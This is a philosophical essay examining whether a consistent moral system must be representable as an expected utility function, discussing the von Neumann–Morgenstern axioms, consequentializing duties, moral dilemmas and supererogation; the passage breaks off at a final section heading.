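# Whether a consistent moral system must take the form of a utility function

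## The question and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of an option, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total is the one to choose. Decision theorists and economists mostly use it as a theory of rational preference. Moral philosophers have also used it to describe what a person ought to do. Some people think, because of the mathematics behind it, that any coherent morality must fit it.

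Suppose a person resolved every conflict among their moral judgments and arrived at a consistent system based on things they value for their own sake. It is an open question whether that system would have to rank options by expected utility. The question concerns an idealised person, since people's actual moral judgments contradict each other, fail to settle hard cases and shift with mood. It still matters, because if the answer is yes, we would know the form of the finished system before working out its content.

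Someone can "have a utility function" in two different ways. Their choices may fit one: some assignment of numbers exists whose expectation they always maximise, though they have never heard of it. Or they may carry an explicit function in their head and try to maximise it, perhaps clumsily, since anyone with limited time takes shortcuts. Neither implies the other. (On a looser usage, "utility function" means whatever determines how a person acts. Everyone has one of those, including people whose choices go round in circles, and the question disappears.)

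To say that a moral system must take the form of a utility function is to say that some utility function must fit what the system permits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, expected utility theory does not require a moral theory to assign explicit utilities to anything, and the existence of a suitable function is a mathematical fact about the structure of what the theory permits. So a person who thinks entirely in terms of promises, rights and gratitude could have a utility function in this sense, even if they never calculate utilities.

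### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a full description of what happens, which may include who acted, how, and from what motive. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so the word covers any risky option and not only raffle tickets. A moral ranking is the relation "at least as choiceworthy as" that a moral system gives over options, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the moral reasons for an option, whether or not those reasons concern its consequences. A utility function assigns a number u(O) to each outcome O so as to reproduce the ranking. The expected utility of a lottery L is then

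EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

with one term for each outcome the lottery might yield.

In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a physician named Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns +100 to the cure, +90 to relief and −100 to death. The formula gives B and C an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 each, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

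The figure of 90 represents how much risk of death is worth taking for a cure. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for a cure, it lies 95 per cent of the way up, so a person with these utilities regards certain relief as exactly as good a choice as a 95 per cent chance of a cure with a 5 per cent chance of death. They ought therefore to prescribe a drug with a 96 per cent chance of curing the patient and a 4 per cent chance of killing him in place of A. Hardly any doctor would accept that risk for a skin complaint, so the encyclopedia's number, which is only an illustration, is surely too low. A doctor willing to accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death would need to put relief at 99.9998.

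### Ordinal utility and the kind that can rank gambles

If Jill knew only that the cure was better than relief and relief was better than death, she could assign the outcomes any numbers in that order. She could give relief −50 without changing the order, but drug A's expected utility would then be −50, below the 0 of B and C. An ordinal utility function records only the order of outcomes. Expectations computed from it have no significance because they change with the arbitrary choice of numbers.

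Some economists thought that order was all anyone could measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences traces this view to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that social scientists could not accurately measure amounts of pleasure and should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons. In the 1930s other economists wanted to exclude anything richer than order. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, in a simpler version, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 showed how to measure more than order. The method places a middle outcome on a scale between the worst and best outcomes by finding the gamble between those two that is exactly as choiceworthy as getting the middle outcome for certain. The gamble's chance of the best outcome fixes how far up the scale the middle outcome lies. This is how relief got its 90 from the 95 per cent above.

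The method doesn't fix the zero or the unit. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, compares this with temperature. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" reflects only the choice of scale. Jill could likewise put death at 0, relief at 0.95 and the cure at 1, or use any other scale that keeps relief 95% of the way from death to the cure, without changing any verdict.

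An ordinal function requires fewer assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that one exists for any finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed two further axioms, continuity and independence, to get a function whose expectation orders lotteries. These axioms govern how the ranking responds to probabilities. Showing that a moral system puts outcomes in order therefore does not show that it ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the claim people dispute.

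### Why having a utility function does not make a view utilitarian

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of the word "utility". In utilitarianism it means pleasure or, in most contemporary versions, welfare, and the right act is the one that produces the greatest total for everyone. In decision theory it covers whatever the agent cares about, such as welfare, duty or the kind of person they want to be. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had sympathies both for the view that only pleasure has intrinsic moral value and for the view that only a person's own pleasure ultimately motivates them, and they did not properly distinguish the two uses. Schwarz adds that one can speak of "moral utility" and take the numbers from any ethical theory.

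The axioms concern a single ranking and include no rule for adding anything up across people. *Pinpointing Utility* (2013), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, concludes that other people's preferences, if they matter, count within the utility function as part of what makes one outcome better than another. An egoist could have a utility function, and so could someone who cares mainly about keeping promises, because an outcome may include the fact that the agent broke a promise.

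Even for a utilitarian, utility in the formal sense can differ from total welfare. Suppose one option yields 50 units of total welfare for certain and another gives an even chance of 110 units or none. The gamble has the higher expected welfare (55), but a total utilitarian can rank the certain 50 above it and still maximise expected utility if their utility function rises with total welfare but flattens out enough. Neither expected utility theory nor utilitarianism as a ranking of outcomes determines which attitude to take to risks in total welfare.

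### Terminal and instrumental value

If any values can go into the function, the natural candidates are terminal values, the things a person values for their own sake. Instrumental values are things a person values because of what they bring about. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia and wants to save her life. The first wish depends on a belief about what penicillin does. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and her chance of surviving is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility is then 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would stop wanting to give it, but the utilities of survival and death would not change. Instrumental value depends on beliefs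 about causes and is not part of the utility function.

People can find it hard to tell which of their own values are basic and which derive from other values. Yudkowsky mentions people who want to ban guns to reduce crime. On inspection, reducing crime gets its value from human lives and happiness, though it may feel like a basic aim.

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, but other values can still outweigh it. A person who values their sister's life in this way would still let her die if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky accommodates this by treating her recovery and the Earth's subsequent destruction as a single outcome with one utility.

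This fix is sensible, but it makes terminal values different from utilities. People value features of the world, such as a life or a beautiful building, while utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, and the axioms don't guarantee that the number for an outcome is the sum of the numbers for its parts. *Pinpointing Utility* gives the example of someone who likes sandwiches and sunny days but was brought up to find bread in the sun horrifying. A complete list of terminal values is therefore not a utility function until someone decides how the items combine, and there may be no single correct way to combine them.

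People also use "terminal value" to mean a value that, like an axiom, is not open to argument, so two people who differ over it can only note the difference and move on. But a value that isn't derived from anything else can still be revised, and people do report having been argued out of values that had felt fundamental. A person has a utility function at a given time if their values determine a suitable ranking at that time, whether or not those values would survive more reflection.

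### Disagreement within one person

"Sorting out every conflict" is also ambiguous, because a person can have several kinds of inner conflict. For example, a woman might have to decide whether to leave her money to a hospital or to the repair of a cathedral.

She may hold judgments that contradict each other. For example, she may think that the hospital is the more choiceworthy option and that one should always carry out a parent's dying wish, when her father's dying wish was that she save the cathedral. Given that wish, her two judgments cannot both be true, so she has to give up at least one of them.

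She may instead have values that conflict in this case. She cares about welfare and beauty, each for its own sake, and the hospital does more for welfare while the cathedral does more for beauty. These values don't contradict each other, so she has no belief to give up. She has to judge which option is better overall, or accept that there is no overall verdict.

Or she may be unsure which moral theory is right. For example, she may be certain that welfare matters but only half convinced that beauty matters in itself. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than the facts of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also illustrates it with welfare and beauty.

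Conflicting values and divided confidence can produce identical choices, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose one woman is sure that a unit of beauty (B) counts half as much as a unit of welfare (W). She ranks options by W + 0.5B. Another is 50 per cent confident that beauty counts for nothing and 50 per cent confident that it counts as much as welfare. If she averages the two theories, and a unit of welfare is worth the same on both, she gets 0.5W + 0.5(W + B), which is also W + 0.5B. A good argument that beauty has no value in itself should move both women, but it would resolve a doubt the second already has, while the first would have to give up something she was sure of. The averaging also relied on a common unit of welfare, and it is much less clear where a common unit could come from if the theories are, say, utilitarian and Kantian.

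In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz argues that conflicting values must somehow be weighed into one overall ranking because a person has to make a single choice, and can't take one act on moral grounds and a different act on emotional grounds. He grants that the ranking's determinacy and numerical precision are an idealisation. His argument seems right, but it follows only that the woman will sign one will or another, not that her values rank every will she might have signed, let alone every lottery between wills.

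### Two senses of consistency

A person's moral judgments are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Decision theorists often use "consistent" in a stronger sense, to mean that a person's ranking obeys the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The dispute is over whether the first kind of consistency requires the second.

Imagine a doctor who holds that a cure is better than relief, that relief is better than death, and that no chance of killing the patient, however small, is worth taking to get a cure instead of relief. These views don't contradict each other. Von Neumann's method, however, requires some gamble between cure and death that is exactly as good as relief, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the existence of such a gamble "is not a logical truth". If death is assigned 0 and a cure 100, no number for relief fits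 the doctor's ranking. Any number below 100 gives the gamble a higher expected utility than relief when the risk of death is small enough, and 100 makes relief as good as a cure. The doctor's view may seem unreasonable, but showing that it is would take a moral or practical argument, not logic alone.

The gap is wider for some axioms than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains only the judgments a person actually makes and doesn't require a judgment about every pair of options. For transitivity, there is arguably no gap. John Broome argues, and Larry Temkin denies, that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If Broome is right, someone who denies transitivity comes close to contradicting themselves.

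The claim that a consistent moral system must have a utility function is true by theorem if "consistent" means "obeys the axioms", but it does not follow if "consistent" means only "free of contradiction". To defend the claim in the second sense, one has to argue that a moral system that breaks an axiom is defective in some way other than contradicting itself. *Pinpointing Utility* favors the axioms but calls the wish to obey them "just another intuition, to be weighed against the rest". On that view, a strong enough moral conviction could outweigh an axiom. Anyone who thinks moral convictions must always give way needs a separate argument for each axiom, since a ranking can violate one while satisfying the others.

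## The theorem that turns a consistent ranking into a utility function

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any ranking of lotteries that obeys four axioms orders them by the expected value of some utility function. They had a person's preferences in mind, but the proof also works for a moral ranking, with "at least as choiceworthy as" in place of "at least as preferred as".

The ranking has to cover a very large set of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the set includes getting each outcome for certain and every mixture of any two lotteries in the set, so a lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. One of its examples is a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an even gamble between a million dollars and death. Only the final chances matter, so this is the same lottery as a 40 per cent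 chance of a banana, a 30 per cent chance of a million dollars and a 30 per cent chance of death.

LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists the four axioms for preferences. For a moral ranking they amount to these claims:

- Completeness: the system has a verdict on every pair of lotteries, however unlike the two are.
- Transitivity: "at least as choiceworthy as" carries along any chain of lotteries, from the first to the last.
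- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as choiceworthy as B. So no outcome is so bad that even the smallest risk of it is too high a price for an improvement.
- Independence: A is at least as choiceworthy as B if and only if a lottery that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, is at least as choiceworthy as one that gives B with the same probability, and C otherwise. What happens in the C case makes no difference to how A and B compare.

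### Building the function

Suppose Ben has borrowed money from a friend and promised to repay it by Friday. He might repay everything on time, repay everything a month late, repay half on Friday and never the rest, or repay nothing. His moral system ranks these four outcomes in that order. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that such an order exists.

The next step concerns lotteries whose only prizes are the best outcome (full repayment on time) and the worst (no repayment). The lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome always ranks higher, which follows from independence. For example, suppose one lottery gives an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and another gives 70 per cent. Both give the best outcome in 70 cases out of 100 and the worst in 20. In the remaining 10 cases, the first gives the best outcome and the second gives the worst. By independence, only those 10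 cases affect the ranking, so the first lottery ranks higher. These lotteries therefore form a scale running from a 0 to a 100 per cent chance of the best outcome.

Continuity gives every other outcome a utility between those of the best and the worst. For Ben, repayment on time gets 1 and no repayment gets 0. He could wait for his wages and certainly repay a month late, or he could put what money he has into a quick deal that will either let him repay on time or leave him unable to repay anything. At some chance of success, say 70 per cent, the deal and the wait are equally choiceworthy, so late repayment gets a utility of 0.7. Late repayment can't also tie with the deal at a different chance of success, because by transitivity the two versions of the deal would tie with each other, and the one more likely to succeed is better. Suppose that repaying half ties with the deal at a 40 per cent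 chance of success, and so gets 0.4.

If the deal has an 80 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.8 and Ben ought to prefer it to waiting. If the chance is 60 per cent, he ought to wait.

It remains to show that the numbers also work for lotteries between middling outcomes. Imagine a plan with an even chance of late repayment and of half repayment. Independence allows Ben to replace late repayment with its equivalent on the ruler, a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, and then to replace half repayment with a 40 per cent chance of it. By transitivity, what he has after both replacements is still exactly as choiceworthy as the original plan. The total chance of the best outcome is now

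0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

which is also the plan's expected utility. The same replacements turn any lottery into a chance of the best outcome equal to its expected utility, and a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. So the ranking goes by expected utility. Nobody had to assume that averaging is the right way to handle risk, since the average appears here as an ordinary total probability.

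A system with no best or worst outcome can use any two outcomes that it ranks unequally as 0 and 1. If a 50/50 gamble between a better outcome and the outcome at 0 ties with the outcome at 1, the better outcome gets 2.

The converse also holds. Any system that ranks all these lotteries by expected utility obeys all four axioms, so a system that violates any of them cannot take this form for the whole set of lotteries.

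### What the ranking fixes

Suppose v is another function whose expectation reproduces the same ranking. An outcome O ties with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(O) and the worst otherwise, so v must give that lottery the same expected value as O:

v(O) = u(O)·v(best) + (1 − u(O))·v(worst) = v(worst) + u(O)·[v(best) − v(worst)]

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added, which is why only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

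On a scale from −50 to 50, for example, late repayment gets 20 and half repayment gets −10. The step from half repayment to late repayment still equals the step from late repayment to repayment on time, as it does on both scales. The equal steps mean that late repayment for certain ties with an even chance of half repayment or repayment on time. Johanna Thoma, in a survey chapter also titled *Decision Theory*, notes that the ratios between such steps are the same for every function that fits the ranking, and that decision theorists often use them to measure aversion to risk.

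Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's version (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from a ranking of acts, but the ranking has to include some very strange acts, such as one that brings everyone total bliss even if a meteor wipes out humanity. Richard Jeffrey's version applies preferences, probabilities and utilities all to propositions, and it determines the probabilities and utilities less precisely than Savage's does. Broome (1990) defends Jeffrey's version as a theory of valuation in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*.

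### Utility, reasons and goodness

Even if Ben knew his utility function, he might do better not to consult it. Thoma notes that expected utility theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide for making them. People who estimate expected utilities badly may do better with simpler rules. A person whose finished moral system had a utility function might therefore have good reason to follow maxims about promises and honesty.

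Utility need not explain why an option is right, either. Late repayment got 0.7 because Ben's system ranks it level with a particular gamble. It would be circular for him to say that it ranks there *because* its utility is 0.7. His reasons for the ranking are that he gave his word and that his friend needs the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about representation theorems in general: one can often go from preferences to utilities and back, so the theorems can't show which is more basic.

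We need a further assumption to conclude that the function measures how *good* each outcome is. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. This is the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expectation of good. Suppose an independent measure of goodness put late repayment halfway between the worst outcome (0) and the best (100). A deal with a 60 per cent chance of success would then have an expected goodness of 60, against 50 for waiting. Ben's system would still rank waiting higher, because its expected utility is 0.7 and the deal's is 0.6. Like the total utilitarian who is cautious with total welfare, he obeys all four axioms but accepts a lower expected goodness for the sake of safety.

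Someone who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis will answer that we have no such independent measure, and that if Ben's considered view puts late repayment at 0.7, that is how good he takes it to be. Broome thinks the hypothesis can be justified by bringing together the different contexts in which we evaluate things (across people and across times), but not by expected utility theory alone. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, doubts that it holds for any notion of good that we have before we start theorising about rational choice. He thinks a person may reasonably be cautious about good in that sense.

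Ranking options by choiceworthiness may give a different order from ranking them by goodness. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome imagines a valley that is about to flood on one side or the other. Flood-control works would leave all the farmers modestly prosperous. Without them, half the farmers will be ruined and the other half will grow rich. Every farmer optimistically expects the other side to flood, so they all oppose the works. Broome asks his readers to adjust the details until they are sure that building is better, and then says he is inclined to think that the government should not build, since everyone is against it. Anyone who agrees with him thinks the government should choose the worse option. A utility function fitted to that verdict would give not building the higher expected utility.

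### Whether the theorem justifies maximising expected utility

The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Many decision theorists add that rational preferences obey the axioms, and conclude that rational people maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can fit the description without maximising expected utility by their own desires and beliefs. In their example, drinking a glass of fine whisky has the greatest expected utility for Jones, given what he actually wants and believes, but he pours it down the sink. He fails to maximise his own expected utility, yet he violates no axiom so long as his preferences as a whole match those of some possible maximiser, in this case a puritanical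 one.

The moral version of Jones would be someone who is convinced that suffering matters most but whose consistent ranking would suit a person who cared only about etiquette. The theorem would give him a utility function, but it would misstate his terminal values. This can't happen to the idealised person, but only because we stipulate that their ranking expresses their values, which the theorem doesn't establish.

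To repair the argument, its defenders need to add that the utilities in the theorem are the person's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg think this fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. The empirical claim has no support, because real people reliably violate the axioms and we have no evidence about the minds of people who don't. The definition makes the advice to maximise expected utility empty, because anyone who has utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, and the advice doesn't apply to anyone else.

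One obvious reply is to claim only that we ought to choose *as if* we were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this "gives up the game", since it only repeats the starting assumption that our preferences should obey the axioms. This seems right, but it matters less here than it does for the decision theorists they criticise, because the claim that a moral system must take the form of a utility function was an "as if" claim from the start. Their answer does mean that the theorem adds no support of its own, so the case for the claim depends entirely on the axioms. The theorem is still useful for finding out what the axioms commit us to. Few people who read the four axioms would guess that, once they had settled how each outcome compares with gambles between the best and the worst, the axioms would determine how they must treat every other risk.

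Others have tried to save the stronger conclusion. David Christensen replaces the claim about real utilities with the norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer to stake a prize on the first. Lyle Zynda holds that the only real facts about degrees of belief are about their order. Meacham and Weisberg respond that countless functions that aren't probabilities would also satisfy Christensen's norm, and that on Zynda's view nobody could think one thing *much* more likely than another. Christensen's and Zynda's proposals are both defences of probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took for granted, so they don't help with the moral question.

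Thoma reports a defence that does not use the theorem. Richard Pettigrew argues that if utility captures everything an agent cares about, the agent should be guided by their best estimate of how much of it an option will yield. The best estimate is the expectation, because Bruno de Finetti proved that for any other weighted sum, some expectation is closer to the truth whatever happens. The argument requires utility to be a real quantity that exists before anyone ranks gambles. It also assumes that choosing under risk is a matter of estimating that quantity, which a cautious person could deny. Ben can agree that 60 is the best estimate of the deal's goodness and still think that the chance of ending with nothing counts against the deal.

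### What kind of attitude could obey the axioms

Wedgwood approaches the axioms by asking what a preference is. He argues against what he calls the neo-Humean view, that rational choice means maximising the expected satisfaction of one's preferences, whatever they are. He favours a neo-Aristotelian view, on which rational choice means maximising expected goodness.

He first objects that the theorem requires preferences over infinitely many lotteries, and that finite human beings can't be obliged to have infinitely many preferences. Decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that it is enough if a person's preferences could be *extended* to a complete ranking without incoherence. But there are often many such extensions, each with its own utility function. The objection has less force against a moral system than against a person's preferences. The rule "minimise the expected number of deaths"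 ranks infinitely many lotteries, although nobody has thought about most of them.

Wedgwood then considers several things that "preferring A to B" might mean. One is liking A more, but likings respond to only part of what matters, and it isn't irrational for them to conflict. I can like a man's company for his wit and dislike it for his callousness, so in one way I like seeing him more than not seeing him, and in another way less.

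Preferring A to B might mean being disposed to choose A or, in the version Wedgwood takes most seriously, counting A and not B among the eligible options if one counts either. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in the army and one in the church, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Both are eligible. If a third option is added, the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer eligible because the new one is plainly better, but the church still is. So the person "prefers" the church to the original army career in the second situation but not in the first, and no fixed pair of utilities can reproduce that. One could treat the original army career as a different prospect in each situation, but Wedgwood replies that the theorem needs the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries, which this move makes impossible.

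Finally, preferring A might mean judging that A is better. This doesn't work if it means thinking A is *probably* better. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident that A is better than B by 1 unit and 49 per cent confident that B is better than A by 100. They ought to choose B. Preferring A must instead mean assigning it a higher expected goodness than B. Preferences of this kind obey transitivity and independence. But Wedgwood concludes that the account now relies entirely on goodness, which makes utility redundant as a measure of preference.

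On this view, a moral ranking could obey the axioms, because it consists of judgments of choiceworthiness rather than likings. But Wedgwood assumes from the start that rational choice maximises *some* probabilistic expectation of value. Judgments based on expected goodness will satisfy independence, but that is no reason for someone who doubts that morality requires us to go by expectations to change their mind. His own theory also doesn't yield a single utility function. Cases like the two careers lead him to hold that choiceworthiness sometimes ranks options only partially and that it depends on which other options are available. Broome, by contrast, argues in *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, that "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, both for what is good for a person and for what is good overall. But even if he is right about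 goodness, the valley example suggests that a ranking by choiceworthiness needs a separate defence.

### The argument in full

The case for thinking that a finished moral system must take the form of a utility function then looks like this:

- P1: A moral system free of conflict yields a ranking of options, including lotteries, by how choiceworthy they are.
- P2: That ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and independent.
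- Conclusion: There is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking.

The conclusion follows from P1 and P2 by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject P1 or at least one of the four claims in P2. P1 is easy to overlook because the theorem starts from a ranking. But many moral systems consist of duties, permissions and prohibitions instead, and a list of what Ben must, may and must not do does not yet rank all his options from best to worst.

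## Rewriting duties and permissions as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentializing is philosophers' standard method for turning a list of duties, permissions and prohibitions into a ranking. It treats whatever the moral system counts for or against an act as part of the act's outcome, then ranks the outcomes so that right acts have the best ones. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works on any plausible moral theory. If he is right, Ben's list of what he must, may and must not do would yield a ranking, so P1 would hold and only the four axioms would be left to argue about.

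The method works because an outcome can include the act itself. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's procedure. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, we give the broken promise a weight that nothing else can outweigh.

### A duty not to kill one person to save five

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you must refuse. Ranking the outcomes by number of deaths favors killing the sixth stranger, and so does treating killings as bad in themselves, because refusing leads to five killings and complying leads to one. To match the duty to refuse, the ranking must take account of who does the killing. For you, the outcome in which you kill one person must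 rank below the outcome in which the mafia kills five, even if a bystander has no reason to rank them that way.

The time of the act may matter too. Suppose you poisoned five people yesterday and can make the antidote only by killing a sixth. If you refuse, you will have killed five people instead of one, so a ranking that minimises your own killings favours killing the sixth. Anyone who thinks that killing would still be wrong needs a ranking that gives special weight to what you do now.

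With the agent and the time in the outcome, the numbers are easy to supply. If the duty gives way only when more than 1,000 lives are at stake, we can put each death you fail to prevent at −1 and a killing you commit now at −1,000. Refusing the mafia then scores −5 and complying scores −1,000. (An absolute duty would put every outcome in which you kill below every outcome in which you don't, which causes trouble for continuity once there are risks of killing.)

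This rewriting produces a separate ranking for each person, and perhaps for each moment. Brown thinks the resulting theory is not consequentialist, because he takes consequentialism to be the view that there is exactly one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. If I ought to prefer the world in which you violate a right to the world in which I do, and you ought to prefer the reverse, no single ranking of worlds can be right for both of us. One could instead rank pairs of a world and a person, such as "this world, as me". But nobody has to choose between being me in one world and being you in another, so many such rankings fit the same verdicts, and Brown concludes that none of them can be *the* good.

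This objection matters less to whether one person's system has a utility function, since any function that fits the permitted choices is enough. But if the system contains duties tied to the present moment, the person has a separate function for each time rather than one for life.

### Which verdicts yield a ranking

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, find that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), Paul Hurley argues that the method fails even for standard Kantian ethics. But he requires the result to be a substantive form of consequentialism, and a theory can be represented by a utility function without meeting that requirement.

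Brown gives a precise test. He proves that a theory's verdicts come from maximising exactly one complete ranking if and only if they meet three conditions. One is that the verdicts don't depend on who the agent is, which we can drop if we are interested in a single person's choices. The other two are:

- No dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if A is right and B is wrong in some choice, then B is wrong in every choice in which A is available.

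These two conditions are enough to give one person a complete and transitive ranking. To compare two options, ask which would be right if they were the only ones available. At least one would be, so this covers every pair. Suppose transitivity failed, so that A is right in a choice between A and B, and B is right in a choice between B and C, but A is wrong in a choice between A and C. Consider a choice among all three. A is wrong in the choice between A and C, so by dominance it is wrong here too. If B were right here, A would be wrong in the choice between A and B, which it isn't. So B is wrong. If C were right here, B would be wrong in the choice between B and C, which it isn't. So all three options are wrong, which the first condition rules out.

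For simplicity, Brown considers only outcomes that are certain, but the argument also works if A, B and C are lotteries. It establishes completeness and transitivity, but not continuity or independence.

### Moral dilemmas

Some moral systems fail the first condition. Suppose someone holds that breaking a promise is always wrong, and then carelessly makes two promises they can't both keep. Whatever they do will be wrong.

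Dreier dismisses theories with this implication as implausible. Brown agrees that dilemmas are implausible, but considers their possibility a substantive moral question. Logic doesn't settle it. "It is wrong to break the first promise" and "it is wrong to break the second" contradict each other only if we add that people always have some permissible option. A person could resolve every conflict among their judgments and still believe that some situations leave no permissible option.

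Martin Peterson has suggested using a circular ranking. If A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, then every option is worse than some other option, so every option is wrong. This reproduces the dilemma, but the ranking is not transitive, so no utility function could fit it.

I think a better reply is that even in a dilemma we can usually say which wrong is worse. For example, someone who is going to commit murder ought at least to do it gently. A utility function could rank breaking the second promise as the lesser wrong, and we could base sensible advice on that ranking. But the ranking would not show that the person who takes this advice still acts wrongly.

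### Permission to do less than the best

Most people think that morality often permits us to do less good than we could. If a single ranking determines what is permissible, several options are permissible only if they tie for the top. Such a ranking cannot represent supererogation, where one act is morally better than another but both are permissible.

This causes trouble with dominance in satisficing theories, on which an option is right if it is good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much total welfare as every alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If they produce 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. Whether 80 is right when 100 is available therefore depends on the other options.

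*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a case from Joe Horton that makes this kind of menu-dependence hard to dismiss as a quirk of one theory. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. But if you could reach only one child, saving that child would be permissible and even heroic.

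The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions on permissible choice that together make a theory maximising. Contraction consistency requires that an option permissible on a long menu stays permissible on any shorter menu that includes it. Horton's case satisfies this condition, because doing nothing and saving both are permissible on the long menu and remain so when other options are removed. Expansion consistency requires that if two options are both permissible on a short menu, then on any longer menu they are either both permissible or both impermissible. Horton's case violates this condition, because doing nothing and saving one are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding the option of saving both makes saving one wrong and leaves doing nothing permissible.

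No single set of utilities can reproduce these verdicts. Doing nothing and saving one are both permissible on the short menu, so they must have the same utility. Doing nothing and saving both are permissible on the long menu, so these must too. All three options then have equal utility, which means saving one should also be permissible on the long menu.

Horton was worried instead that if doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that someone who won't save both ought to save neither. That would be a terrible thing to tell a person who is willing to save one. His solution is that anyone willing to sacrifice their arms for one child is obliged to save both. Pummer objects that nobody would then perform a supererogatory sacrifice, since being willing to make it would turn it into a duty. The solution would also require less of a selfish person than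 of a generous person who hesitates. And it doesn't restore expansion consistency, because the original verdicts still apply to anyone unwilling to save either child.

Pummer holds that if you aren't going to save both children, you are permitted to save one. He argues for this with a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children, another saves the same hundred and another child's foot, and pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. It is permissible to press neither and wrong to press the first, but it would be absurd to insist that someone who won't press the second must let a hundred children die. He concludes that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one.

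If that is right, Horton's case does contain an orderly ranking by moral betterness, with saving both at the top, then saving one, then doing nothing. But the ranking doesn't determine what is permissible. P1 would be true of the strength of moral reasons, but a utility function fitted to the ranking would leave out the part of the moral system that determines what the person may do instead of the best.

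Two rankings can do what one can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory, Schefflerian utilitarianism, on which an act is wrong only if some alternative beats it in two respects: how good it is for others, and how good it is for everyone when the agent's own welfare counts ten times. The factor of ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia admits, but it will do for an illustration. If a child's life is worth 1 and your arms are worth 0.3, the scores are:

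| Option | Good for others | Good for everyone, with yours counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save one | 1 | −2 |
| Save both | 2 | −1 |

Saving both scores higher than saving one in both columns, so saving one is wrong. Without the option of saving both, each remaining option scores higher in one column, so either is permissible. These are the verdicts that seemed right. The system is consistent and mathematical, but it has two utility functions and a rule for using them together. Choosing better numbers for one function therefore wouldn't remove the counterexample.

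### If outcomes can include anything

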